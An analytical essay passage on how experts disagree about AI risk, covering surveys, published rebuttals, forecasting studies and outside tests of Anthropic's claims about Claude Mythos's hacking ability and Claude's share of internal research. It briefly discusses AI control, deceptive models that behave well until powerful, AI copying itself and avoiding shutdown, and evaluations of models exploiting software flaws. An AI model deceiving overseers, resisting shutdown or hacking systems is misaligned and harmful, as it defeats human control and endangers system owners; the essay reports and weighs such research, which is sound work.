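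Experts are sometimes more alarmed than the public. The median expert gave a 62 percent chance that AI will cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median superforecaster said 70 percent, and members of the public said 35 percent. But experts are also more hopeful. In the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), 57.5 percent of experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 42 percent of the public.

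Even a careful survey can be misreported. For one early question, panellists guessed what share of the panel would say, at the end of 2030, that progress had been rapid. The institute first published their answers as the probability of rapid progress. But a panellist who is certain that a quarter of the panel will call progress rapid is not giving rapid progress a one-in-four chance. The institute revised the report after readers objected, according to a discussion of its *Introducing LEAP*.

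Surveys also differ in what they count as a "catastrophe." In late 2025, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 specialists about 24 kinds of AI risk for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. The specialists gave 18 of the 24 at least a 10 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if present policies continue. AI with dangerous capabilities ranked highest, at 21.5 percent. These figures are much higher than LEAP's 1 percent, but a million deaths or $100 billion in losses was enough to count as catastrophic, whereas LEAP's threshold is around 800 million deaths. The respondents were also specialists in AI risk, rating the risks they knew best. They answered three times and saw one another's anonymous reasons between rounds, but still disagreed most about how likely the worst outcomes were.

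O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, seem to contradict all this. They analysed answers that 4,260 AI researchers gave in the summer of 2024, and published the results in March 2026. Only about 3 percent named existential risk when asked what one thing worried them most. Worries about malicious use, misuse, misinformation and jobs were all more common. O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that public debate gives extinction far too much prominence, and they criticise Grace's survey for asking researchers to make predictions instead of letting them say what concerns them.

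The two results are compatible, because a researcher may give extinction a 5 percent chance and still worry more about disinformation, which is already happening. The most common worry, malicious use, came up in under 11 percent of answers. Answers about existential risk, alignment and control, superintelligence and human disempowerment together made up at most about 10 percent. The 3 percent figure is good evidence that few researchers put extinction first, but it does not show that the other 97 percent reject the danger. The survey also found that 87 percent of researchers thought AI's benefits outweigh or balance its risks, compared with 57 percent of the British public.

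O'Donovan and colleagues also describe two surveys that compared specialists with the public. In one, 41 percent of 2,352 AI scientists saw both high risks and high benefits, about twice the share among the public. In the other, the Pew Research Center surveyed 1,013 AI experts for a report published in 2025. The experts were more optimistic than the American public, but both groups wanted more regulation.

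Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Of the 475 people who gave their views for a panel report by AAAI (2025), 76 percent thought that scaling up existing approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI, according to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*. This was a reasonable summary of opinion in March 2025, but opinions about the technology go out of date quickly, and a good deal has happened since.

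In spring 2026, the LEAP experts' median forecast was that by the end of the year, the best AI model would be able to complete software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours, with an 80 percent success rate. Before the survey closed in May, METR had published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos. AI systems have also become good enough to win the International Mathematical Olympiad, over a decade earlier than forecasters predicted, according to Kestin and Soares. Researchers had begun to revise their expectations before the AAAI report. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys by Grace and colleagues, the forecast dates moved earlier for 21 of 32 tasks and later for the other 11.

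This evidence makes the 76 percent figure too dated to quote as current expert opinion. It doesn't prove that scaling alone will produce AGI, partly because labs have changed how they train models as well as how large they make them. Researchers' poor record at predicting capabilities also doesn't show whether they overestimate or underestimate the risk of extinction, because faster progress leaves less time to make AI safe but could also bring better tools for doing so.

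### Compared with Iraq

Experts on Iraq agreed with one another before 2002 much more than AI researchers do now, and few doubted that the United States could deter Saddam Hussein. The comparison is rough, because the evidence of that agreement comes from articles and intelligence estimates rather than polls, and containment was already in trouble. But almost any specialist a reporter called in early 2002 would have given reasons to doubt that Hussein would attack America unprovoked, while a reporter who calls one AI researcher may hear the danger put at 0 percent or at 60 percent.

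Expert opinion is so spread out that Kaufmann's plausibility test can hardly identify an inflated claim about AI. One in ten respondents to the 2023 survey gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 25 percent chance, so the test could rule out little except claims that such an outcome is nearly certain. It is no better at catching false reassurance. The median for extinction was 5 percent among respondents in both universities and industry, so grouping them by workplace doesn't narrow the range either.

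When experts disagree widely, anyone can also find a qualified ally, as both sides did over Iraq. On AI, a campaigner and a lab can cite the same survey of thousands of researchers, the campaigner for the share who fear extinction and the lab for the share who expect good outcomes.

Surveys reveal little about how good anyone's reasons are. The organizers estimate that the 2023 questionnaire took a median of 16 minutes, and it did not ask people to defend their probabilities. Dietterich doubts that most respondents carried out a careful risk analysis. Readers are more likely to find one in published arguments and organized forecasting contests between the two sides. The answers were also anonymous, so a researcher could disagree with an employer, a funder or a famous colleague without ever having done so in public.

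## Published rebuttals and organized debates between the two sides

Unlike a survey answer, a published rebuttal includes reasons. Readers can check whether it addresses the argument the other side actually made, whether the other side replies, and whether either side says in advance what would change its mind.

### AI as normal technology

In April 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published the most developed sceptical case, *AI as Normal Technology*, with the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI to change society as much as electricity or the internet did, but over decades, because companies have to turn new methods into products, and then people and organizations have to adopt those products and rearrange their work around them. Electricity barely raised measured productivity for nearly forty years after Edison opened his first central power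 station, because factories gained little until their owners redesigned them around production lines.

Narayanan and Kapoor think the same delays limit the danger, because AI does harm when people use it. They consider a robot told to fetch paperclips from the shop as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down long before anyone trusted it with something important. For more capable systems, they rely on control, which includes monitoring what an AI does, limiting what it can access and stopping it automatically when it crosses a threshold. They think this can work without solving alignment, the problem of getting an AI to act as its makers intend.

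Scott Alexander answered them in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), which quotes their essay at length and disputes six of its claims. The project had earlier written *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI automates AI research and soon becomes far more capable than people.

In discussing adoption, Narayanan and Kapoor looked at institutions such as hospitals, where one tool for predicting sepsis missed two-thirds of cases. Alexander, a doctor, cites a study in which 76 percent of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their institutions. Narayanan and Kapoor answer such figures in their essay by noting that 40 percent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but it accounted for at most 3.5 percent of working hours. Alexander thinks hours are a poor measure, because an official could get a tariff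 formula from a chatbot in one sitting.

His better point is that a lab can use its own model for AI research without waiting for institutions such as hospitals to adopt it. If the danger comes from AI that improves AI, slow adoption elsewhere offers little protection.

The two sides come closest to a direct clash over control. Alexander accepts that control can work for AI of roughly human ability but doubts that it will work much beyond that. He points out that even with good computer security, the CIA still has to worry about whether its own employees are Russian spies. The paperclip example doesn't answer this objection, because a deceptive AI would behave well in minor jobs until it had more power. But Narayanan and Kapoor discuss deception separately, and acknowledge that leading models have already shown some. They call it an engineering problem in which developers have an advantage,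 because they can examine the inside of the system they are testing. The two sides therefore disagree about whether detection will keep up with deception, a question researchers can study.

The exchange is less satisfactory on what the essay calls speculative risk, meaning a risk that further observation could show to be zero. One example is the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth. Narayanan and Kapoor put catastrophic misalignment in this category but not nuclear war, because no observation now will reveal whether a war is coming. Alexander replies, rightly, that the distinction is a matter of degree. He argues that skilled forecasters' estimates of the risk of nuclear war have also differed tenfold, and that hidden facts, such as whether a government is already planning an invasion, could settle much of that question too.

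He then reads the essay as advice to neglect speculative risks, and compares this to thinking in early March 2020 that a pandemic was too uncertain to worry about. This is unfair, because Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to pay for research into such risks, build early warning systems and strengthen defences that would help however AI turns out. They oppose restricting powerful models to a few developers because they think this would concentrate power and make society less resilient.

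### Looking for a disagreement

Narayanan and Kapoor declined to answer Alexander point by point. In September 2025 they wrote in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, that he had mostly talked past them and that they would probably talk past him in another essay. For example, they had argued that human ability depends more on tools than on biology, and he had objected that there was no reason for evolution on the savannah to produce perfect forecasters. They preferred moderated conversations and had taken part in eight to ten over the previous year.

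In July 2025, Kapoor joined a two-day workshop where people from both camps looked for a strong disagreement about the next few years but found none. In November, both teams published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* in Asterisk, based on a draft by the researcher Nicholas Carlini. They agreed that alignment is unsolved, that current AI should not control critical systems, and that labs should have to disclose their safety measures and let independent auditors test their models.

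They also said what would count against the sceptics. They defined "strong AGI" as AI that can do virtually everything people do, as well as the best people but faster and cheaper. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their view will have failed if companies develop and deploy it within a decade. Few people in this debate commit themselves so clearly, though the result would come too late to serve as a warning. The three *AI 2027* authors gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for strong AGI, but did not name a date by which they would give up their view if it had not arrived.

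Both camps signed a forecast that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. By August 2026, models were solving important open problems in mathematics. How independent they were depends on how much help mathematicians gave them, but the forecast already looks too cautious.

*AI 2027* has also erred in the other direction. Within months of publication, its forecasters had pushed back their median dates for strong AGI by two to four years. They later reported that progress was running at about 65 percent of the pace they had predicted, according to a comment on Second Thoughts, a blog about AI. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, had published a forecast in 2021 of what 2026 would look like. Narayanan and Kapoor call his predictions about the technology eerily accurate and his predictions about its social effects mostly wrong, as he conceded. One forecaster's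 record proves little, but it fits their theory, which implies that capabilities will arrive on time and their social effects will lag.

Their own position has also changed. In September 2025 they thought AI researchers were nowhere close to recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates AI research, and they hardly discussed it because they believed outside obstacles would stop it from producing superintelligence. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) take the possibility seriously and announce a research organization that will measure progress towards it. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but still think the speed of AI's effects will depend on how quickly people and organizations change, citing examples such as resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers.

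Kapoor and colleagues think two opposing groups are mistaken. The first, which includes many heads of AI companies and some of the industry's fiercest critics, expects superintelligence to overcome every obstacle. The second treats existing professions and rules as fixed and wants AI to fit around them. In medicine, the first group predicts that AI will soon cure nearly all diseases, and the second replies that clinical trials take years, while Kapoor and colleagues ask how to make the trials faster.

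Alexander's point about the labs is still the best reply, since research inside a lab doesn't have to wait for clinical trials. Kapoor and colleagues have some evidence on this. They had frontier AI agents carry out open-ended research, and expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. Kapoor and colleagues conclude that AI does much better on tasks with checkable answers than on open-ended ones, and they plan to repeat the test regularly with newer models. If reviewers start to accept the papers, that will be evidence against the sceptics' own position.

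Some rebuttals are written without knowledge of earlier ones. *AI is not normal technology* appeared on the forum LessWrong a year after the original essay. Its author discovered Alexander's reply only after posting and admitted that the two pieces overlapped heavily.

### A sceptical forecast under strain

Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans, particularly teams with simple software, at forecasting events such as elections. Anyone can follow this prediction from month to month. Speed gives computers a decisive advantage in chess, but they expected no such advantage in forecasting, because chance limits how accurate anyone can be and trained people are already close to that limit. They made the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests, and pointed out that existing tests involve only small sacrifices, such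 as giving up a £20 bonus to charity.

When they published, AI was far behind professionals at forecasting. The forecasting platform Metaculus regularly compares a team of the ten best AI programs with ten professional forecasters. In the second quarter of 2025, the programs trailed by about 20 points per question. By spring 2026 they trailed by 1.25, and *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) puts the latest gap at 0.26, which is well within the range of chance. Four of the ten professionals still finished ahead of every individual program.

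Other evidence supports this. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI agents had probably matched skilled forecasters on its own benchmark (de Neufville, 2026, *Tetlock Among the Machines*). A year earlier de Neufville had written that the best language models could not compete with the best human forecasters. He has changed his mind, though he now also works with a company that makes AI forecasters. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, makes a stronger claim but relies partly on stories of profits, including a founder's account of a program that turned $35 into $2 million on a prediction market in seven months. Founders whose programs lost money have less reason to report their results, so these stories may not be representative.

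Given these results, the claim that AI can't compete with good forecasters is out of date. The results don't yet refute Narayanan and Kapoor, who predicted only that AI would not do better than them. The two sceptics think trained people are already near the limit of forecasting accuracy. If that is right, the programs' scores should now level off, and if the scores keep rising, the sceptics underestimated how much room there was to improve.

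In their 2025 newsletter, Narayanan and Kapoor added that advances in AI would improve the human side of the comparison too. This makes their position harder to disprove, because people who can consult the best AI can always copy its answer and so need never do much worse than it does. A fairer test would be whether people using AI beat the same AI working alone. In chess, as they point out, a person can hardly do better than defer to the machine.

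### Hype, present harms and motives

Some critics object to the whole subject. The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argue in *The AI Con* (2025) that promises of superintelligence and warnings of doom are both hype that distracts from the harm companies are doing now. Bender's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that the term "artificial intelligence" has never referred to a coherent set of technologies. John McCarthy and his colleagues coined it in a funding proposal for a 1956 summer project, when they needed a label for a collection of separate problems. She writes that the label still helps companies sell things because it suggests that a single technology can fold proteins, play chess and translate.

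This is a good reason not to treat a success in protein folding as evidence about chatbots. It is a weaker objection to warnings about frontier models, because those warnings can be restated without the word "intelligence". The models have also become harder to describe as unrelated tools. An AI superforecaster is usually an ordinary frontier model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, with an added program that guides it through the research, and models of this general kind also translate text and solve mathematical problems.

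In *The left is missing out on AI*, Kagan-Kans (2026) complains that the political left has decided AI is something to hate, mock and ignore, and has left the discussion of its future to the right. That may be true, but it criticizes a movement and doesn't answer Bender's argument about the term. None of this affects the case against present harms either, because a biased system that rejects a job applicant does the same damage whether or not a later system is dangerous.

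In 2023, the law professor Ryan Calo made a related charge in Undark, that talk of extinction serves AI companies. Hundreds of researchers and executives had just signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Calo thought most of the signers were sincere, but he argued that discussing a hypothetical catastrophe is much cheaper for companies than fixing errors, bias and surveillance, and that describing a product as powerful enough to end the world makes it more attractive to buyers.

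He also saw no obvious path from models that predict the next word to an AI that could evade every attempt to contain it. Part of this is now out of date, since even Narayanan and Kapoor accepted two years later that leading models sometimes deceive, but a model that sometimes deceives is still far from being able to evade every attempt at containment.

In *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) compares AI companies with the tobacco firms that decided in 1953 to answer evidence of harm by calling for more research. He thinks AI executives instead talk up future dangers to make present ones look small. As evidence, he notes that Elon Musk and other executives called for a pause in March 2023 and then did not pause. But an executive who feared AI and expected rivals to carry on might do the same. Kayser-Bril doubts that there was a secret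 plan, and thinks it more likely that executives noticed the story worked and kept telling it.

In *Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders*, a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares write that they and others were warning about AI years before today's labs existed. They told Musk and Sam Altman that starting OpenAI seemed foolish before the two co-founded it. Many of the people who warn now are academics or politicians with nothing to sell. Altman wrote in 2015 that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence, but when he addressed Congress in 2023, he listed privacy, disinformation and other concerns without mentioning extinction. That omission would be odd if he was using the threat to impress politicians, although he did sign the extinction statement the same year.

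Yudkowsky and Soares have their own stake in the debate, since they are selling a book and Soares runs an institute devoted to the danger from AI. But they want to stop the race to superintelligence, and that would go against the AI companies' interests.

They add that nobody can learn how a machine will behave by studying executives' motives. That is true for arguments anyone can examine, but motives matter more when a claim rests on tests only the lab has seen.

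### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tested whether the two sides would converge if they had enough time and a reason to listen. It recruited eleven people concerned about AI and eleven sceptics for an adversarial collaboration, a study in which opponents work together to find the source of their disagreement. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The concerned participants were specialists whom the institute found through Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, and through the effective altruism movement.

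Over eight weeks, the participants read background material, made forecasts, and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent about 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant about 31. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, they ended nearly as far apart as they began.

| Median chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | At the start | At the end |
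|---|---|---|
| Concerned group | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |

Many participants did not attribute even these small changes to arguments they had heard during the project. To move from 0.12 to 20 percent, a sceptic would need evidence about 200 times more likely to appear if a catastrophe is coming than if it isn't, which is stronger than any ordinary news about AI.

Misunderstanding does not seem to explain the gap, because members of each group could summarize the other's arguments well. Different expectations about the near future also explained little of it. The participants looked for cruxes, which are questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar evaluator would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The institute estimated that settling one of the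 top cruxes would narrow the 20-point gap by about 1 percentage point. The July 2025 workshop had the same trouble two years later with different people. Both sides could therefore feel vindicated if the next few years go roughly as they expect.

The two groups' forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. The median sceptic gave a 30 percent chance, and the median concerned participant 40 percent, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being. This question covered more outcomes than the one about 2100, so the figures are not directly comparable. Still, the sceptics did not think AI was harmless, even though they put the danger this century at about one in a thousand.

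In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, the institute's research director, says the two groups started from different assumptions. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and wanted strong evidence before expecting anything else. The concerned group thought that creating something more intelligent than people would naturally bring drastic change. Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with *AI 2027* over much the same assumptions.

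The institute chose these 22 people because they disagreed strongly, so less committed people might have changed their views more. They also finished before most of today's evidence existed. The result is still evidence against the hope that patient discussion will bring informed opponents closer to agreement, at least when nobody can check the answer.

### Two audiences

Ordinary audiences have less invested in the argument. In June 2023, the Munk Debates in Canada held a debate on the motion that AI research and development poses an existential threat. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark argued for it, and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argued against. According to *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, 67 percent of the audience supported the motion before the debate and 33 percent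 opposed it.

Munk Debates (2023) reported that only 3 percent of the audience had changed their opinion, while the blog Global Nerdy put the sceptics' gain at 4 percent. The sceptics won because the side that gains votes wins, but most of the audience still disagreed with them. More people may have switched sides than the change in the totals shows. If 13 percent of the audience had abandoned the motion and 10 percent had come to support it, the totals would have moved by only 3 points.

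The Harvard audience that heard Soares in March 2026 moved the other way. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes, and then Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, questioned him for 35. Kestin raised objections he had collected beforehand, including that language models may be better placed to understand human values because they learn from human writing. Soares and Kestin then wrote up the results themselves.

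The 20-point rise in the median estimate of the risk overstates how much opinion shifted. People chose from bands such as 40–60 and 60–80 percent, so the median could only jump from the middle of one band to the middle of the next. The mean rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. Kestin and Soares could match the before and after answers of 89 people, of whom 54 stayed in the same band, 29 moved up and 6 moved down.

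Even before the talk, 93 percent of these people agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70 percent of American voters in a 2023 poll. Only half of the roughly 180 attendees gave matched answers. Respondents also had to assume that AI companies would go largely unimpeded, which probably raised their estimates.

Having a second speaker may explain the different results, but the two events differed in too many ways to show this. Each side had its own advocates at the Munk Debate, while a moderator raised the objections at Harvard. Supporters of the motion in Canada also started with a two-to-one majority, which they could lose.

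At Harvard, people's estimates before the talk did not depend on how much they knew about the subject. Afterwards, those who had known less gave higher estimates than those who had known more. Confidence rose most among people who had known only a little, by 0.8 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.3 for the whole group.

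## Two lab claims followed from announcement to outside test

The speakers at the Munk Debate and at Harvard argued about events that nobody can test yet. A claim about what an AI model can do today is easier to check, if the checker has access to the model. In April 2026 Anthropic announced a model that it considered too good at finding and exploiting software flaws for general release. In September it estimated that its AI, Claude, led about a quarter of the company's research and development. Outsiders tested the first claim fairly directly, but they could test the second only indirectly.

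### An announcement that outsiders could not check

On 7 April, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to a limited group of companies and open-source developers so that they could repair important software before models of similar ability spread. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) reported that the model could, when asked, find and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and every major web browser. It counted thousands of flaws of high or critical severity, including one that had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The ability came with general improvements in coding and reasoning, not from training for this work.

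Only about 50 companies had the model, so almost nobody else could repeat the work. Outsiders also couldn't inspect most of the results, because more than 99 percent of the flaws were still unpatched and publishing the details would have helped attackers. Carlini and colleagues acknowledged that this made some of their claims "difficult to verify".

Anthropic offered two partial substitutes. For some undisclosed flaws, it published a hash of the document describing the flaw. A hash is a short string of characters computed from a document, and it identifies the document like a fingerprint. Anthropic promised to release each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw, and anyone could then confirm that it was the one the company had held in April. Until then, a reader couldn't tell whether the document described a serious flaw or a trivial one. Anthropic also paid security contractors to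 check reports by hand. In 198 reports, the contractors gave the same severity rating as the model 89 percent of the time and came within one level 98 percent of the time. That is decent evidence about those 198 flaws, but the figure of "thousands" depended on the rest being similar.

In Milgrom's model of disclosure, withholding information implies that it is unfavorable, because publishing it has no downside. Publishing the details of an unpatched flaw could seriously harm other people, so Anthropic's silence about them was weak evidence either way. Critics had to rely on the system card and the few flaws that software makers had already fixed.

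### The critics' objections

The day after the announcement, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus published *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown*. He objected that Anthropic had switched off some of the target's protections, so the result was a proof of concept and not an immediate threat. He added that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, could already do a fair amount of what Mythos did, and that Mythos was only incrementally better than other recent models. Marcus felt "that we were played", but he also took the demonstration as a reason to get regulation in order.

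In *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, Cal Newport argued that the ability was not new. In 2024 GPT-4 had exploited 87 percent of the known flaws that researchers gave it, and Anthropic's previous model, Opus 4.6, had already found more than 500 unknown ones. On one benchmark Mythos scored 83.1 percent and Opus 4.6 scored 66.6, which Newport considered solid incremental progress. The failure rate, however, fell by about half, from 33.4 to 16.9 percent. There is no agreed threshold for calling an improvement a leap.

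Much of the evidence about open-weight models came from AISLE, a start-up that sells AI security tools. It gave eight models the flawed code behind one of Anthropic's showcase examples, and all eight found the flaw. But AISLE stated in its report, which a reader quoted beneath Newport's essay, that the models received the flawed function directly, often with hints, and that their results were an upper bound. Finding a flaw in a function you have been given is much easier than finding it somewhere in an operating system. A count of detected flaws also means little without a count of false alarms, because a model that called all code flawed would never miss one. The same reader pointed out that Newport had listed this experiment twice, once under AISLE's researcher and once under the head of Hugging Face, who had only quoted it.

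The most detailed criticism came from the security researcher Davi Ottenheimer, in flyingpenguin's *The Boy That Cried Mythos*. Anthropic had announced that Mythos developed 181 working exploits for flaws in the Firefox browser. Ottenheimer traced the number to 250 attempts in the system card, a success rate of 72 percent. Opus 4.6 had already found the flaws, Firefox's makers had patched them, and the test left out some of the browser's defences. Nearly every success used the same two flaws, and without those two the rate fell to 4.4 percent.

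So the 181 exploits were not 181 different ways into a browser, though a reader of the launch post could easily have thought they were. But an attacker needs only one that works. Carlini and colleagues report that Opus 4.6 had produced only two working exploits in several hundred attempts at the same task. Sonnet 4.6, another earlier model, picked out the same two promising flaws but could not exploit them. Ottenheimer dismissed this last step, from finding a flaw to exploiting it, as mechanical. Anthropic's Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) wrote in May, in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, that the model's ability to turn flaws into complete attacks had concerned them most. AISLE's experiment mostly tested whether models could recognise flaws, so it did little to address that concern.

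Some critics doubted that Mythos was unique but did not dispute the danger. Newport quotes the security expert Bruce Schneier as writing that nobody needed Mythos to find the flaws it found. *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (Schneier and Lie, 17 April 2026) argues that a technology able to find thousands of exploitable flaws should not depend solely on the judgment of its makers.

### AISI's tests in April and May

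AISI also had access to the model and published its results within about a week of the announcement. The first exercise in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* was a set of puzzles in which a model has to break into a small system and retrieve hidden text. Mythos solved 73 percent of the expert-level puzzles. No model had completed one before April 2025.

The second exercise was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, from first exploring the network to taking it over completely. AISI estimated that a human expert would need 20 hours to finish it. Mythos was the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Opus 4.6. Mythos failed to complete a separate exercise that simulated an industrial control system.

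AISI's staff had told the model to attack and given it a foothold in the network. The network had no active defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. AISI concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended companies on its own once it had access, but that the test could not show whether it could attack well-defended ones.

By 14 April the programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now*, had described AISI's report as independent support for Anthropic's claim. That was fair regarding the model's general skill, but AISI used its own exercises and did not check the thousands of flaws in real software.

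In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gave results for a newer version of Mythos. It completed the company attack in 6 of 10 attempts and the industrial exercise in 3 of 10. The rise from three to six successes on the company attack is weak evidence of improvement. If both versions had the same 45 percent chance of success, a gap of at least three would appear by luck about a quarter of the time. The first completion of the industrial exercise is stronger evidence.

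OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also completed the company attack in 3 of 10 attempts, so Mythos had been unusual for only a few weeks. According to The Decoder, GPT-5.5 was slightly ahead on isolated expert tasks, and AISI saw the ability as a by-product of broader gains in reasoning and coding. This supports the critics who denied that Mythos was one of a kind, but not those who thought the danger was small, because two companies now had such a model.

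AISI also tracks the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete, measured by how long a human expert would take. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, and in February 2026 it estimated every 4.7 months. Mythos and GPT-5.5 both beat the faster trend by a wide margin, though they succeeded so often on AISI's longest tasks that it could not measure the models' limits precisely.

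XBOW, a private security firm, had ten experts test Mythos. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reports that the firm called it "a major advance". Mythos missed 42 percent fewer flaws than Opus 4.6, and 55 percent fewer when it could also read the source code. It was weaker at tasks that needed judgment. Anthropic had said Mythos could cost five times as much as an Opus model. XBOW found that giving GPT-5.5 more time often produced equal or better results for less money.

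### The December result

AISI then spent five months building a much harder network, called Zero Energy. It had stronger security than the company network in the April test, which had contained a weak path for models to find, and it had no deliberate way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both of these OpenAI models compromised the network in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

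Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of the runs it finished, with a median time of 42.6 hours and a median cost of $429. AISI's chief executive had expected the network to hold for much longer.

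The test was still easier for the attacker than a real company's network would be. AISI switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, nobody was defending the network, and a setup mistake gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended. The result therefore shows what the models can do without those safeguards, but it is little evidence of what a member of the public could get them to do.

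### Which objections held up

Marcus was right that Anthropic's Firefox test was easier than a real attack, and AISI's April exercise had a similar weakness. Some readers drew the broader conclusion that AI can break into only neglected systems, which held for less than eight months. Ottenheimer had written that Mythos loses wherever defences are present. The December models came from another company, so they don't prove him wrong about Mythos, but his description would now badly mislead anyone who used it as a guide to AI in general.

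The objection about open-weight models has held up less well. AISLE's hints removed most of the task's difficulty. In tests in 2025, AISI found open-weight models 6 to 10 months behind the best closed ones. The gap had since narrowed, but AISI would not predict whether open-weight models would match the latest jump. Anthropic said it held the model back to allow time for patching software, and a delay of several months could be valuable for that.

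Whether Mythos was only an incremental improvement depends on the comparison. *Claude Mythos #3*, by the blogger Zvi, describes an analysis by Ramez Naam in which Mythos rose above the trend for Anthropic's models but was only narrowly ahead of OpenAI's. On that reading, Anthropic had caught up but the industry had not sped up. The analysis used a general index of ability, though, and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt questioned whether it meant anything. AISI's hacking tests are more relevant, and they showed a jump.

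The complaint that nobody had verified the "thousands" of flaws was correct in April, but later checks partly addressed it. According to Ottenheimer, Anthropic reported 23,019 findings, of which the model rated 6,202 as high or critical. People had checked 1,752 and judged 90.6 percent of those, about 1,590, to be real flaws. Ottenheimer reasonably warns against applying that percentage to the unchecked findings, since reviewers may have started with the most promising ones. He remained critical, noting that software makers had patched only 75 flaws.

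Ottenheimer had nonetheless gone from complaining that there was no outside confirmation to complaining that the confirmed share was too small. Neither Marcus's post nor Newport's essay carries a correction, and Newport's essay still counts the AISLE experiment twice. Newport had written that readers should almost entirely discount AI companies' claims until someone independent verified them. By that standard, after AISI's report he should have given much more credit to the claim about Mythos's hacking ability, but only somewhat more to the claim about thousands of flaws.

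### How much of its research Claude leads

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published on 17 September 2026, estimated that Claude led about 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. Campbell (2026) sensibly put "leads" in quotation marks in the title *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, because the number depends on what the word means.

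The Chinese news site IT之家's report *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) explains the method. Anthropic sampled about 15,000 research tasks from its work records, internal messages and other documents for July 2026, and sorted them into 378 detailed categories. Claude studied how staff carried out the tasks and how much AI contributed. A separate copy of Claude then placed each on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy, devised by the research group Epoch AI. At the level below full autonomy, called "leading", the AI does most of the task from a general instruction and a person supervises. Claude reached full autonomy on none of the work, but it was at least a collaborator on more than 90 percent.

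Claude thus both described its own contribution and graded it. The estimate could still be right, and the rise since February is probably too large to be explained by how Claude graded. Outsiders could check the estimate by grading a random sample of the same tasks without seeing Claude's answers, much as the contractors did with the 198 flaws.

The percentage also doesn't measure speed. If the 26 percent were a share of working time and Claude did its part instantly, the other 74 percent would take as long as before, so research would go only about 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). For research to go twice as fast, people would have to do the remaining 74 of every 100 hours of work in 50 hours. That is possible if Claude also helps with most of their work, but the 26 percent figure doesn't show whether this happens.

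Anthropic let METR examine the speed of its AI development. METR studied internal data and interviewed employees over about 11 weeks, according to Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had been a year earlier, and believed that help from AI explained much of the difference. In August, Anthropic did not yet think that its research was moving twice as fast as it would without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). The two statements are compatible because METR compared Anthropic's pace with its pace a year earlier, while Anthropic compared it with the pace it would have without AI.

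### Tests of whether AI can do research alone

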